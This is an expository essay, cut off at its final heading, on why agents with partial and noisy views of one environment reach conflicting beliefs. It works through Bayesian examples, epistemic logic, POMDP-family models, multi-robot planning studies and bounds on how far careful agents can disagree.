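# How partial views of one environment lead agents to conflicting beliefs

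## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Agents that share an environment often disagree about it because each senses only part of it. An agent here is anything that observes and forms beliefs. The question is how much partial and imperfect observation can make two agents disagree when neither lies or reasons badly. Philosophers, economists and physicists have worked on versions of this question.

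A woman lives on a street where one house after another has sold above its asking price. Her brother, three states away, has watched the houses near him stand empty while their owners cut the price. When a pollster asks them whether house prices in the United States are rising, she says yes and he says no, and both are answering honestly. Kuchler and Zafar (2019), in *Personal Experiences and Expectations about Aggregate Outcomes*, found this pattern in survey data. People extrapolate from recent price changes where they live to future changes in the whole country, and those who experience unemployment themselves grow more pessimistic about national unemployment. Kuchler and Zafar estimate that local experience widens the spread of national house-price forecasts by nearly 9%, so most of the disagreement has other sources. Research described in Boston University's *Climate Change Skepticism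 May Hinge on Personal Experience* similarly links local record temperatures to belief in global warming, although partisanship has a stronger influence on that belief.

### Shafee's explanation

In *Network of Perceptions* (2009), Fariel Shafee, a physicist at Princeton, gives a general account of why agents with partial views of one environment form conflicting beliefs. The paper went online in January 2009, though its first page is dated 2018. Shafee treats perception as a physical event. Something in the environment disturbs a sense organ, which passes the disturbance on to longer-lasting states in the brain and then returns to rest.

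Sense organs lose information because their parts have to act together to send any signal. A cell in the retina fires only above a certain intensity of light, and the human ear transmits sound only between 20 and 20,000 hertz. The duration of a neuron's electrical pulse limits how finely the brain can separate events, and the neuron can record nothing during the refractory period after each pulse. Organs also share connections, so greater precision about one kind of signal reduces precision about another. These limits vary slightly between individuals, and Shafee concludes that the same environmental state can produce different beliefs in two agents.

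The other half of the argument is that agents observe different parts of the environment. An agent interacts only with things that match the scale and range of its organs, so it has what Shafee calls a scaled "window" onto a local piece of the environment. Both global changes and chance fluctuations affect what happens in that window. Agents with different windows encounter different fluctuations and perceive the same global variable differently, "giving rise to conflicting beliefs about the same state".

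Parts of the 2009 paper's claim appeared in earlier work. Shafee's *A Spin Glass Model of Human Logic Systems* (2002) assumed that agents differ slightly in perception and that each acts on the "truth" she perceives. An appendix to *Chaos and Annealing in Social networks* (2004) compares perception to a flat being's view of a solid world, which it knows only as a projection onto its own surface. The appendix adds that an agent confined to her own perceptions cannot prove that anyone else's differ. In *Interacting Agents in Social Networks* (2008), agents agree on a broadly shared idea of the world through communication, but each has her own independent connection to the world. The 2009 paper adds a mechanism by which fluctuation and lost detail would produce the different projections.

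The paper describes this mechanism only in words. Its mathematics comes from the theory of spin glasses, disordered magnets in which competing forces pull each atom's magnetic moment in different directions. Shafee writes down an energy for a society, with one term for an agent's internal ties, one for its ties to other agents and one for its ties to the environment, and lets the system move towards low energy. Further equations cover the penalty for acting on an imagined future and the probability that an agent accepts other agents' beliefs, which depends on how well the beliefs match its own, how many other agents there are and how urgent the matter is. None of the equations describes two agents who estimate one global variable, each from its own partial view. The model therefore gives no figure for how often they should come into conflict, how badly, or for how long, and the paper contains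 no simulation or data. It also does not define "conflicting", which could mean anything from a small difference in confidence to flat contradiction.

### Terms, and one calculation

Testing the claim requires distinguishing four things. The *global state* is the fact about the whole environment that the agents form beliefs about, in this case whether national house prices are rising or falling. A *window* is the part of the environment, in space, time or kind of signal, that an agent can sense. *Noise* is chance variation in the environment or the sensor that makes signals differ even when the global state is the same. For example, prices in some towns fall even when the national market rises. *Coarse-graining* replaces detailed signals with fewer categories, so that different details look the same to the agent. If the brother remembers only that prices near him "went down", he can't distinguish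 a fall of half a percent from a fall of fifteen percent.

Some of Shafee's examples fall into different categories under these definitions. The limits of hearing and the refractory period belong to the window, because a sound at 30,000 hertz or a flash during the refractory period leaves no trace. The firing threshold and the width of the pulse are cases of coarse-graining, because they group together intensities or moments that a finer instrument would distinguish.

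The remaining terms come from Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a matter of degree and measures it by probabilities. An agent's *prior* is her set of probabilities before she takes an observation into account, and her *posterior* is the set she has afterwards. Hanti Lin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, breaks the step from one to the other into simple operations. List the possibilities, so that exactly one of them holds. When evidence arrives, set the probability of every possibility that it excludes to zero. Then multiply all the others by one common factor, so that the total is again one. The factor has to be common because evidence that is true in two possibilities cannot, by itself, tell between them; if the agent thought one twice as likely as the other before, she should still think so. For a hypothesis H and evidence E the result is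 Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

The left side is the posterior probability of H, and the right side combines the probability of the evidence if H is true, the prior probability of H, and the overall prior probability of the evidence.

Lin illustrates the rule with a coin whose chance of landing heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, and the same numbers will do for the siblings. Suppose that prices go up in 60% of towns when the national market is rising, and in 40% of towns when it is falling. Both siblings know this, and both start at 50% for a rising market. Each looks at one town. Hers went up, so her posterior for a rising market is

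(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6

Prices in his town went down, which has a probability of 0.4 in a rising market and 0.6 in a falling one, so the same calculation gives him a 0.4 probability of a rising market. If prices in different towns move independently given the national state, each further town multiplies the odds of a rising market by 1.5 when its prices go up and divides them by 1.5 when they go down. In *log-odds*, the logarithm of those odds, each town adds or subtracts about 0.41, using natural logarithms. After seeing prices rise in three towns and fall in none, the sister would assign a 77% probability to a rising market.

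The siblings also have a *common prior*, meaning that they would hold the same probabilities if they had the same evidence. Philosophers dispute this assumption. Subjective Bayesians accept any prior that obeys the laws of probability, so in their view two faultless agents could have identical evidence and still disagree. The assumption isolates the effect of the senses, because any difference between the agents' posteriors must then come from what they observed.

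### Three grades of conflict

Two agents may merely hold different probabilities, as when the sister is at 77% and her brother, who has seen a single rising town, is at 60%. They may lean opposite ways, with one above 50% and the other below it. Or they may hold contradictory certainties, as when she gives a rising market a probability of 100% and he gives a falling market the same.

The little calculation above has already produced opposite leanings, from a common prior, true observations and correct arithmetic. Contradictory certainties cannot arise that way. To see why, take a possible world to be a complete description, which fixes the national state and also what happened in every town. Evidence excludes some worlds. If the evidence is true, the actual world, call it w, is not one of them. Bayes' rule then divides the probability of w by the prior probability of the evidence, a number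 no greater than one:

posterior of w = P(w) / P(E) ≥ P(w)

So true evidence never lowers the probability of the actual world, and if that probability starts above zero, it stays above zero for both agents. If the sister is certain of a claim, all of her probability lies on worlds where the claim is true. The actual world has some of that probability, so the claim is true in the actual world. Anything her brother is certain of is true for the same reason, so the two cannot be certain of contradictory claims.

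The brother's belief about the global state, whether the market is rising or falling, can become less accurate even as he assigns a higher probability to the actual world. Suppose the market is rising, the sister's town went up and the brother's went down. The prior probability of that world is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.12. Each sibling's observation had a prior probability of one half, so for each of them the probability of the actual world doubles to 0.24. But the brother also rules out every world in which his town went up, and those worlds contained more of the rising market's probability (0.3) than of the falling market's (0.2), so he becomes less confident that the market is rising.

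This result has a counterpart in logic that needs no probabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), the first axiom for knowledge is that whatever an agent knows is true; without it, the remaining axioms describe belief. In one example, three diners may have sauce on their faces. Each sees the other two without noise or error but cannot see herself. Before anyone speaks, each can narrow the eight possible arrangements to two, a different pair for each diner. The diners are therefore ignorant of different things, but every pair includes the actual arrangement, so nothing one diner knows conflicts with what another knows.

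The probabilistic argument has a gap when there are infinitely many possibilities, because the actual world may then start with a probability of zero. Lin gives the case of an agent who spreads her belief evenly over every possible chance of heads between 0 and 1. She gives a probability of zero to the chance being exactly 0.5, although the coin may well be fair. The case extends to two agents who share this prior. If the coin is fair, one agent can learn that the chance of heads is at most 0.5 while the other learns that it is at least 0.5. The first then gives a probability of one to "below 0.5" and the second gives a probability of one to "above 0.5", so they reach contradictory certainties from true evidence and a common prior. This exception is very narrow, because the common prior gave a probability of zero to both pieces of evidence being true together. It also disappears if the agents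 distinguish chances only to some fixed number of decimals and give each value some probability.

Apart from such cases, contradictory certainties point to a fault. An agent may have accepted a false observation. Suppose the brother's newspaper misprints a rise in his town as a fall. If he takes "prices fell" as his evidence, he rules out the actual world. He can avoid this by taking "the paper printed a fall" as his evidence, which is true and lets him allow for a misprint. An agent may also have a wrong model. If the brother assumed that no town ever falls in a rising market, an accurate report of one falling town would make him certain that the market was falling. An agent can also misapply Bayes' rule. Once an agent gives a possibility zero probability, no later evidence can raise its probability through Bayes' rule, because any multiple of zero is zero.

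People who call themselves certain are often very confident rather than strictly certain. Twelve rising towns in a row would take the sister above 99%, and twelve falling ones would take her brother below 1%, without either making an error. Asking each party whether any observation would change their mind can help distinguish the two cases before anyone looks for a fault. As for Shafee's claim, separate windows and independent fluctuations are enough to explain opposite leanings, even strong ones, but strict certainty on both sides needs a further explanation, such as an organ or a habit of mind that turns an uncertain signal into a settled fact.

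Resolving a disagreement should start with finding its cause, which requires a formal model of what each agent could have observed. The cause helps determine whether more data would end the conflict, since an agent can average out some kinds of noise by observing for longer but still cannot see what lies outside her view. The next question is whether talking would end it. The agreement theorems are about when agents with a common prior can knowingly go on disagreeing. Because observing and talking both take time, the agents also need to know what to believe in the meantime.

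## Choosing a formal model of partial observation

The siblings' disagreement took only a line of arithmetic to model because the market did not change, each of them looked at one town, and neither acted on what they saw. Many disagreements are more complicated because the environment changes while the agents watch it, their actions change it, or one agent's best choice depends on what the other believes. Economists, logicians and roboticists have built models for all of these cases. The richer models take far more computation, so it makes sense to pick the simplest one that includes whatever might have caused the disagreement.

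### Information partitions

An information partition sorts every possible state into groups, called cells, so that two states share a cell if the agent cannot tell them apart. The agent learns only which cell contains the true state. She knows a claim if it holds at every state in that cell.

Suppose a house has a fire in the kitchen, a fire in the attic, or no fire, with prior probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%. Ann stands in the kitchen, so her cells are {kitchen} and {attic, no fire}. Ben stands in the attic, so his are {attic} and {kitchen, no fire}. If the kitchen is burning, Ann is certain that the house is on fire. Ben can rule out only an attic fire, so he puts the probability that the house is on fire at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%. He thinks there is probably no fire, although neither he nor Ann observed anything incorrectly. Pooling their evidence leaves only the states that lie in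 both of their cells, in this case {kitchen}.

Partitions suit a fixed state and exact signals. They can also represent noise if each state includes the signals it produced, as when each of the siblings' possible worlds specified the national market and every town. The number of states then grows quickly, and twenty towns with two kinds of market already give about two million. Partitions also raise the question of why the agents should all know the list of states and each other's partitions. In *Interactive epistemology I*, Aumann answers this by building the states out of sentences about what agents know, and shows that this approach is in a sense equivalent to partitions.

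Some agents' information does not form a partition. Suppose Ben notices smoke but never notices its absence. If the attic is burning, he considers only that state possible. If it isn't, he considers all three states possible, including the attic fire. These two sets differ but overlap, so they can't be cells of a partition. More generally, according to Dov Samet, when agents are ignorant of their own ignorance, their information does not form a partition.

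### The logic of who knows what

Partitions leave open where the cells come from. In the framework of Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, each agent has a *local state* at every moment, which contains all the information available to her. An environment state records everything else that matters. Together they form a list:

(s_e, s_1, …, s_n)

Here s_e is the environment state and s_1 to s_n are the local states of the n agents. Fagin and colleagues call this list the global state. The term is broader here than in the siblings' case, because the list includes what each agent has observed as well as the fact in dispute. A *run* is one possible history of global states. An agent knows a claim at a given moment if the claim is true at every moment in every run where she has the same local state.

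This lets us express what one agent knows about another's knowledge. Suppose that exactly two of the diners from the earlier example, Alice and Bob, have sauce on their faces. Both know that somebody does. But Alice sees sauce only on Bob, so for all she knows, her own face is clean and Bob sees no sauce anywhere. So she doesn't know that Bob knows somebody has sauce on their face.

The logic also has a counterpart to pooled evidence, called *distributed knowledge*. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) say that a group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that each member knows would know it. When nothing is burning, neither Ann nor Ben knows that the house is safe, but they have distributed knowledge of it. The concept is useful after an accident, when investigators ask whether any one person could have known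 of a danger or whether the warning signs were scattered among people who never compared them.

The logic has no degrees of belief. As with the diners, what agents know can't conflict, so representing a conflict requires a logic of belief. *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (Baral, Gelfond and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with three agents and a coin in a locked box. At first, everyone knows that nobody has seen which side is up. Agent A distracts C, signals B to watch, opens the box and looks inside. B now knows that A has seen the coin, while C still believes that nobody has. A and C are certain of contradictory things because C missed A looking and did not consider that it might have happened.

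Baral and colleagues model C with a Kripke structure, which is a set of possible worlds with a relation for each agent. The relation links each world to the worlds the agent considers possible there. When the relation represents belief, these need not include the actual world. Their language does not cover an agent who looks again and discovers that her belief was false, so it is better for describing such a conflict than for working out how it ends.

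### Signals with probabilities

Most sensors make errors, and a signal model describes how often. Green and Stokey (1978), in *Two Representations of Information Structures and Their Comparisons*, define one by a set of states with prior probabilities, a set of signals, and a probability distribution over the signals for each state. It can be written as a table of P(signal | state), with a row for each state and a column for each signal. The siblings' table is:

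| | Town goes up | Town goes down |
|---|---|---|
| Market rising | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Market falling | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Noise appears in such a table as a signal with nonzero probability in more than one state. Two states have identical rows if nothing in the agent's window distinguishes them. Coarse-graining merges columns and adds their entries. If every entry is 0 or 1, the signals are exact and the table amounts to a partition.

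Barfuss and Mann (2021), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, give each agent a separate table of this kind and use Bayes' rule to turn an observation into probabilities for the states. The agents themselves learn by trial and error and treat each observation as if it were the true state, without calculating these probabilities. Barfuss and Mann consider this more realistic for animals and people than elaborate calculation. Two such agents with different observations will act as though they lived in different environments, however weakly those observations indicate the true state.

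A Bayesian agent treats the same signal as evidence of limited strength. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, 2018) gives the example of a robot whose sensor puts the nearest wall 3.1 metres away. This reading should raise the robot's degree of belief in that distance but not make it certain, and the robot may need several readings. Its motors are also noisy, so it may move 0.8 metres when it tries to move 0.7.

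A separate table for each agent is enough to work out what she should believe on her own, but pooling the evidence requires the joint probability of both signals in each state. If the signals are independent given the state, this is the product of their separate probabilities. If the siblings had both read about the same town in the same newspaper, multiplying would count one report twice.

### States that change and agents that act

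A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds time and action to the signal model. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2011), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, define it as a tuple:

⟨S, A, T, Ω, O, R⟩

S is the set of states, A the set of actions, Ω the set of possible observations and R the reward for each action in each state. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the state changes from s to s′ when the agent takes action a. O(o | s′, a) is the probability that she then observes o. After each step she updates her belief b as follows:

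b′(s′) = β × O(o | s′, a) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) × b(s)

The sum over all possible earlier states gives the predicted probability of each current state. Multiplying by O takes the new observation into account, and β rescales the results so that they add up to one. The updated belief summarises everything the agent has observed, so she doesn't need to remember the individual observations.

In a standard example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. The contestant can open a door or listen for a growl, which she locates correctly 85% of the time. The reward is 10 for finding the prize, −100 for finding the tiger and −1 for listening. After hearing one growl from the left, she believes there is an 85% chance that the tiger is there. If only the next step counts, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p), where p is the probability that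 the tiger is on the left. This is better than listening only when p is above 0.9, so she listens again. A second growl from the left raises p to 97%, and she opens the right-hand door.

Now suppose that at every turn there is a 20% chance that something else opens a door, after which the tiger ends up behind either door at random. Her 85% confidence drops to 78% before the next growl, which then raises it to 95% instead of 97%. Evidence about a changing state goes out of date, so two agents with identical sensors can disagree because one of them looked earlier.

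For a team, the usual model is the decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, write the version for two agents as:

⟨S, A₁, A₂, P, R, Ω₁, Ω₂, O, T⟩

Each agent has her own actions and observations. P now stands for the transition probabilities, which depend on both agents' actions, and T for the number of steps. O gives the joint probability of the two observations, and R is a single reward for the team. Each agent still forms her own belief about the global state from her observations and the policy she expects her partner to follow.

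The shared reward makes the model unsuitable for agents with competing goals. The model is also hard to solve. Finding the best joint policy is NEXP-complete, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) shows that free communication lowers the difficulty to PSPACE-complete, the class of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

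Pynadath and Tambe also distinguish degrees of observability. Under *individual observability*, each agent can tell the state from her own observation. Under *collective observability*, the agents' combined observations determine the state, even if no single agent's observation does. *Collective partial observability* is the general case, in which the combined observations may leave several states possible.

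Goldman and Zilberstein illustrate the difference with two rovers trying to meet on a grid. Each senses its own coordinates and cannot see the other. If the state consists of the two positions, the rovers have collective observability. If the state also includes terrain that neither can sense, they have only collective partial observability.

It helps to determine the degree of observability before trying to resolve a disagreement. Agents with individual observability who reason correctly never disagree about the state. With collective observability, pooling the evidence settles any disagreement. With collective partial observability, pooling may leave everyone uncertain, or even confident of the wrong answer after an unlucky run of signals. The siblings have collective partial observability, because any mixture of rising and falling towns is possible in either kind of market.

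### Beliefs about another agent's beliefs

An ordinary POMDP treats other agents as part of the environment. In the tiger game, a second contestant could be causing the unexplained door-openings, but the model treats that contestant as random noise. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that the first contestant can't learn anything about the second, however long they play, because the noise has fixed probabilities.

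The interactive POMDP, or I-POMDP, replaces the state with a pair (s, m), where s is the physical state and m is a model of the other agent. The model covers what the other agent has observed, how her senses work and how she chooses her actions. In the tuple, S becomes S × M, where M is the set of possible models, and A becomes the set of joint actions. To update her belief, an agent uses each possible model of the other to predict the other's action. She works out how both actions would have changed the environment and compares the result with her own observation. Then, for each observation the other may have made, she updates the belief in that model as the other would.

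Neither agent can observe or alter the other's mind directly, so each has to learn about the other from effects on the environment. In the two-player tiger game, a door creaks when the other player opens it, and a listening player correctly identifies the other's action from the sound 90% of the time. Suppose a player has heard one growl from the left and thinks there is an 80% chance that the other player will listen and a 10% chance that they will open each door. If she then hears a second growl from the left and no creak, she becomes 97% sure that the tiger is behind the left door. If she also hears the left door creak, the other player has probably opened a door, which would have placed the tiger behind either door at random. She is then just under 90% sure, which is too low for the one-step rule to have her open a door. A player who ignored creaks would be 95% sure in both cases and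 would open a door.

Beliefs about other agents' beliefs can nest without end, so the computation can also go on without end. Modellers therefore start with level-0 agents, which treat others as noise, and let agents at each higher level model those below. With ten possible models at each level, a level-3 agent has to solve about a thousand POMDPs, and it may still mispredict an opponent that reasons at a higher level. The extra computation is worthwhile when agents compete, or when one uses another's behaviour as evidence.

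### Agreeing on an action without agreeing on the facts

Agents who have to act together may not need the same beliefs. *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing* (Kundu, Rafaeli Shimron and colleagues, 2024) relies on *action consistency*. Two decision problems are action-consistent if the same action is best in both, even if its value differs between them. In the tiger game, for example, a contestant who puts 85% on the left-hand door and another who puts 15% on it should both listen under the one-step rule, although they lean towards opposite doors. Contestants at 89% and 91% should act differently, even though they nearly agree.

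Kundu and colleagues turn this into a procedure for two robots with a common goal. Each robot uses its own data to find the best joint action, meaning a move for each of them. It then checks that the other robot would choose the same joint action, whatever that robot might have observed. Finally, it checks what the other would expect of it. If every case leads to the same choice, the robots can act without exchanging data. Otherwise they communicate and repeat the test.

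Agents with different beliefs can choose the same joint action and still choose badly. *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs* (Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman, 2025) describes two robots that search a grid for fires and want to reduce their uncertainty. One has just observed that its own cell, A, is almost certainly empty, and the other has found the same about cell B, but they haven't shared these observations. Roboticists call the resulting beliefs inconsistent, which means only that they rest on different data. Each robot is confident about its own cell and very unsure about the other's, so both choose the joint action in which they swap cells, and each goes to inspect a cell that its partner has just checked. If they had pooled their observations, A and B would both be nearly settled, and both robots should go to a third cell,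 C, which would be the most uncertain.

Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman ran a separate simulation on a two-by-two grid, with sensors that are right 75% of the time. Each robot had one unshared reading of the right-hand cell, and both readings were "empty". The robots could next inspect that cell or the one below them, where they already thought a fire likely. Made-up priors of 50% for a fire on the right and 80% for one below are enough to reproduce the robots' wrong choice. Uncertainty, measured as entropy, is then 0.72 bits for the lower cell. One "empty" reading leaves 0.81 bits for the right-hand cell, so each robot prefers to look there. Pooling the two readings would leave only 0.47 bits, which makes the lower cell the better choice. Both robots therefore choose wrongly even though they assign exactly the same probabilities.

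The wrong choice lowered the score only slightly. The score was negative entropy, so numbers closer to zero are better. Judged on all the data, robots that never communicated averaged −1.37 over 25 runs, compared with −1.31 for robots that shared everything. Scores varied from run to run by more than this difference.

Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman's method has each robot consider every reading its partner might have, find the best joint action for each possible pool of evidence, and choose the action most likely to be best. If no action is likely enough to be best, the robots communicate. In a larger simulation, on a four-by-four grid, robots that never communicated chose different joint actions in half of the planning sessions. A relaxed version of Kundu and colleagues' procedure reduced this to a quarter, but the average score on all the data barely changed, from −7.57 to −7.55. Rafaeli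 Shimron and Indelman's method had the same rate of mismatches with about the same amount of communication, but scored −7.45, close to the −7.44 of full sharing. These differences are also small compared with the variation between runs, but they suggest that most of the gain came from choosing the action likely to be best given the pooled evidence.

### Common modelling errors

Many planning methods assume that all agents start planning with identical beliefs. Kundu and colleagues illustrate the danger with two robots heading for the same goal. Each robot computes a joint action from its own data and carries out its own half. Because their data differ, the robots carry out halves of different plans and collide. This error can be recognized when each agent acted sensibly on its own plan but was wrong about what the other would do.

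If a model leaves out the other agent's sensor, that agent looks irrational. Kundu and colleagues assume that every robot has the sensor models of all the others, so each robot can list what the others might have observed. Without such a list, an agent can't explain another agent's choice when its own evidence doesn't support that choice. For example, if the brother assumed that his sister was watching the same town as he was, her answer to the pollster would seem to him to be a blunder or a lie.

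Other errors show up in the agents' beliefs. If a contestant in the tiger game treats growls as exact, hearing one from the left and then one from the right rules out every state, though this can also have other causes. If she treats another player as noise, her confidence fades at the same rate whether or not a door has creaked. If two agents pool signals from a shared source as if they were independent, they become overconfident, and their joint predictions fail more often than their probabilities imply.

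For a disagreement like the siblings', about a fixed fact that neither party can influence, a signal model is usually enough.

| Model | Represents well | Leaves out | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information partition | Exact signals about a fixed state | Noise, unless the states include the signals | The question is which states each agent can rule out |
| Epistemic logic | Knowledge about other agents' knowledge | Degrees of belief; false beliefs, unless belief replaces knowledge | The question is who could have known what |
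| Signal model | Noise and the strength of evidence | Change over time and the effects of actions | Agents observe a fixed state through imperfect sensors |
| POMDP | A changing state and one agent's actions | Other agents, except as noise | One agent acts and others matter little |
| Dec-POMDP | A team with separate sensors and a shared goal | Conflicting goals | Agents can plan together but must act apart |
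| I-POMDP | Beliefs about other agents' beliefs | Unlimited levels of such beliefs | Agents compete or learn from each other's behaviour |

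## Measuring how much conflict different windows and noise produce

Shafee's account leaves open how much conflict different windows and noise should cause. An example small enough to work out by hand shows what that amount depends on.

### Five cells each

A large field of black and white cells is either mostly black or mostly white, and two agents start out thinking these equally likely. Each cell is black with probability 0.6 in a mostly black field and 0.4 in a mostly white one, independently of the other cells. Each agent sees five cells, and the two agents have no cells in common. The kind of field is the global state, the five cells an agent sees are its window, and the chance colouring of individual cells is the noise.

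As with the siblings' towns, each black cell multiplies the odds of "mostly black" by 1.5 and each white one divides them by 1.5. Since the prior odds are even,

posterior log-odds = (black cells − white cells) × ln 1.5

An agent who sees three black cells assigns a 60% probability to the field being mostly black. That probability rises to 77% with four black cells and 88% with five. It falls to 40% with two, 23% with one and 12% with none.

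Suppose that the field is mostly black. An agent sees a majority of black cells with probability 0.683 and a majority of white cells with probability 0.317. The agents lean opposite ways if one sees the first and the other sees the second, which can happen in two ways:

2 × 0.683 × 0.317 = 0.43

The calculation for a mostly white field is the same with the colours exchanged. So two agents with a common prior, perfect eyesight and correct arithmetic lean towards opposite answers 43% of the time. They agree on the wrong answer another 10% of the time.

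Most of these conflicts are mild. In a *strong conflict*, one agent is at least 77% confident that the field is mostly black and the other is at most 23% confident. This happens when one agent sees at least four black cells and the other sees at most one. In a mostly black field, an agent has a 0.337 probability of seeing at least four and a 0.087 probability of seeing at most one, so strong conflict occurs 2 × 0.337 × 0.087, or about 6%, of the time.

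### More evidence can mean more conflict

Whether agents disagree less as they see more depends on how much they have already seen and on which kind of conflict matters. The table gives the results for separate windows of several sizes. The mean squared gap is the average squared difference between the agents' probabilities, so it gives more weight to large differences.

| Cells seen by each agent | Opposite leanings | Strong conflict | Mean squared gap |
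|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 48% | 0% | 0.019 |
| 5 | 43% | 6% | 0.072 |
| 25 | 26% | 11% | 0.123 |
| 101 | 4% | 2% | 0.030 |

Agents who have seen nothing agree because they both still hold the common prior. When each has seen one cell, they disagree almost half the time, but only with one at 60% and the other at 40%. As they see more cells, they disagree less often but become more confident, so their beliefs are further apart when they do disagree. Strong conflict is therefore nearly twice as common with 25 cells each as with five.

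In this example the mean squared gap depends on a single number, m, which is the average probability that an agent gives to the wrong kind of field:

mean squared gap = m × (1 − 2m)

Without evidence, m is one half and the gap is zero. With unlimited evidence, m and the gap both fall to zero. The largest possible gap is one eighth, when m is one quarter, and the agents come closest to it with 21 cells each. A little more data can therefore move two disagreeing agents further apart, and that alone doesn't show that either is reasoning badly.

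### How far apart careful agents can be

The five-cell example is only one arrangement of windows and noise. Burdzy and Pal (2019), in *Contradictory predictions*, proved a limit that holds for every arrangement, provided that the agents share a prior and interpret their evidence correctly. For any δ below one half, the probability that their estimates differ by 1 − δ or more is at most

2δ / (1 + δ)

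For example, such agents can be 90 percentage points apart at most 18% of the time, and 98 points apart at most 4% of the time. In a strong conflict, the agents are at least 54 points apart. The limit for that gap is 63%, about ten times the rate in the five-cell example.

The proof is long, but *Bounds on the probability of radically different opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) gives a short argument for the slightly weaker limit of 2δ. If an agent with correct probabilities gives a claim a probability of at most δ or at least 1 − δ, it is wrong about the claim at most a fraction δ of the time. When two agents' probabilities differ by at least 1 − δ, one must be at most δ and the other at least 1 − δ, so one of the agents is wrong. Each agent is wrong in this way at most a fraction δ of the time, so the two can disagree this much at most a fraction 2δ of the time.

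Ann and Ben's house from the previous section reaches Burdzy and Pal's limit. If there is a fire, whoever is next to it is certain and the other person gives it a 25% probability, a gap of 75 percentage points. The probability of a fire is 40%, which equals the limit for δ = 0.25. Large gaps are common here because each agent's window reveals one kind of fire perfectly and gives little information about the other.

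Burdzy and Pitman also give a limit for the average gap. If the prior probability of a claim is p, two such agents' estimates differ on average by at most 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. The average gap reaches this limit when one agent sees nothing and the other sees everything. In the five-cell example, where the windows are equally informative, the average gap is 0.21.

These limits can be used to check a pair of forecasters. If they are 98 points apart on a tenth of all the questions they both answer, different information can't be the whole explanation, and either they have different priors or at least one has a wrong model. The check has to include every question both have answered, because including only the disagreements that somebody noticed would make the rate far too high.

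### Overlapping windows and faulty sensors

If the agents share three of their five cells, they lean opposite ways 25% of the time instead of 43%. The shared cells add the same amount to both agents' log-odds, so any difference must come from the two cells that each agent sees alone. Three matching shared cells always outweigh those two, so the agents can lean opposite ways only when the shared cells split two to one.

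Overlap has a greater effect on strong conflict, making it impossible. Strong conflict requires one agent to see at least three more black cells than the other, but agents with only two private cells each can differ by at most two. If they share four cells, the rate of opposite leanings falls further, to 17%.

When the agents share all five cells and see them correctly, they always agree. If each agent has a 10% chance of misreading each cell, and the errors are independent, the agents lean opposite ways 23% of the time. Three-to-two counts are common, and one misread cell can reverse them.

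When the windows are separate, the same sensor errors raise the rate of opposite leanings only from 43% to 46%, because the agents already see different samples. Removing the errors would eliminate all the conflict between agents with identical windows, but would lower the rate by only three percentage points for agents with separate ones. The share of conflict caused by sensor errors therefore depends on the windows, so any estimate of it should specify them.

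### Cells that resemble their neighbours

So far, we have treated each cell as independent evidence, but in many environments nearby cells tend to be alike. Towns in one region share employers and weather, so the sister learns less about the national market from rising prices in three towns near her home than from rising prices in three towns scattered across the country.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. They measure the resemblance by the intracluster correlation ρ, which is 0 if members of the same cluster are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. A sample of n members from one cluster is then worth as much as this many independent observations:

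effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The denominator is called the design effect. With ρ = 0.2, five neighbouring cells are equivalent to 2.8 independent ones, 25 to 4.3 and 101 to 4.8. However many cells the agent adds, the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which is five here. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that, in a sample from several clusters, the effective number ranges from the number of individuals, when cluster membership makes no difference, down to the number of clusters.

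When clusters are large, even weak resemblance among their members can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *Differential associations of the timing and amount of social media use* studied medical and dental students in Pakistan, with an average of 36 from each of ten institutions. A correlation of 0.01 between students at the same institution would reduce the effective sample from about 364 to 269, and a correlation of 0.02 would reduce it to 213. Most such correlations in educational research lie between 0 and 0.20, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*.

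Agents who ignore clustering become overconfident. As an extreme case, suppose the field consists of large blocks in which all the cells have the same colour, and each agent's five cells lie within one block. The five cells then give no more information than one, so an agent who sees five black cells should be 60% confident that the field is mostly black. If she treats them as independent, she will be 88% confident but right only 60% of the time.

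Two such agents looking at different blocks conflict strongly 48% of the time. In those cases they see different colours and hold probabilities of 88% and 12%, when they should hold 60% and 40%. If they look at the same block, they always agree, with 88% confidence, but are wrong 40% of the time. Clustering can therefore make a conflict look more serious, or an agreement look better supported, than it is.

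A rough remedy is to divide the log-odds by the design effect. This is exact for certain normally distributed measurements with equal correlations and approximate for black and white cells. An agent who sees 15 black cells and 10 white ones, and treats them as independent, arrives at a probability of 88%. With ρ = 0.2 the design effect is 5.8, and dividing her log-odds by that lowers the probability to 59%. If ρ is 0.5 for neighbouring towns, the sister should arrive at about 65% after seeing three rising towns, rather than 77%.

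Agents who can choose their windows do better to spread them out. *German health interview and examination survey for adults (DEGS)* notes that, in a national health survey, adding places is more efficient than examining more people in each place. In the block example, five cells from five different blocks are worth five times as much as five from the same block.

### Windows that lean one way

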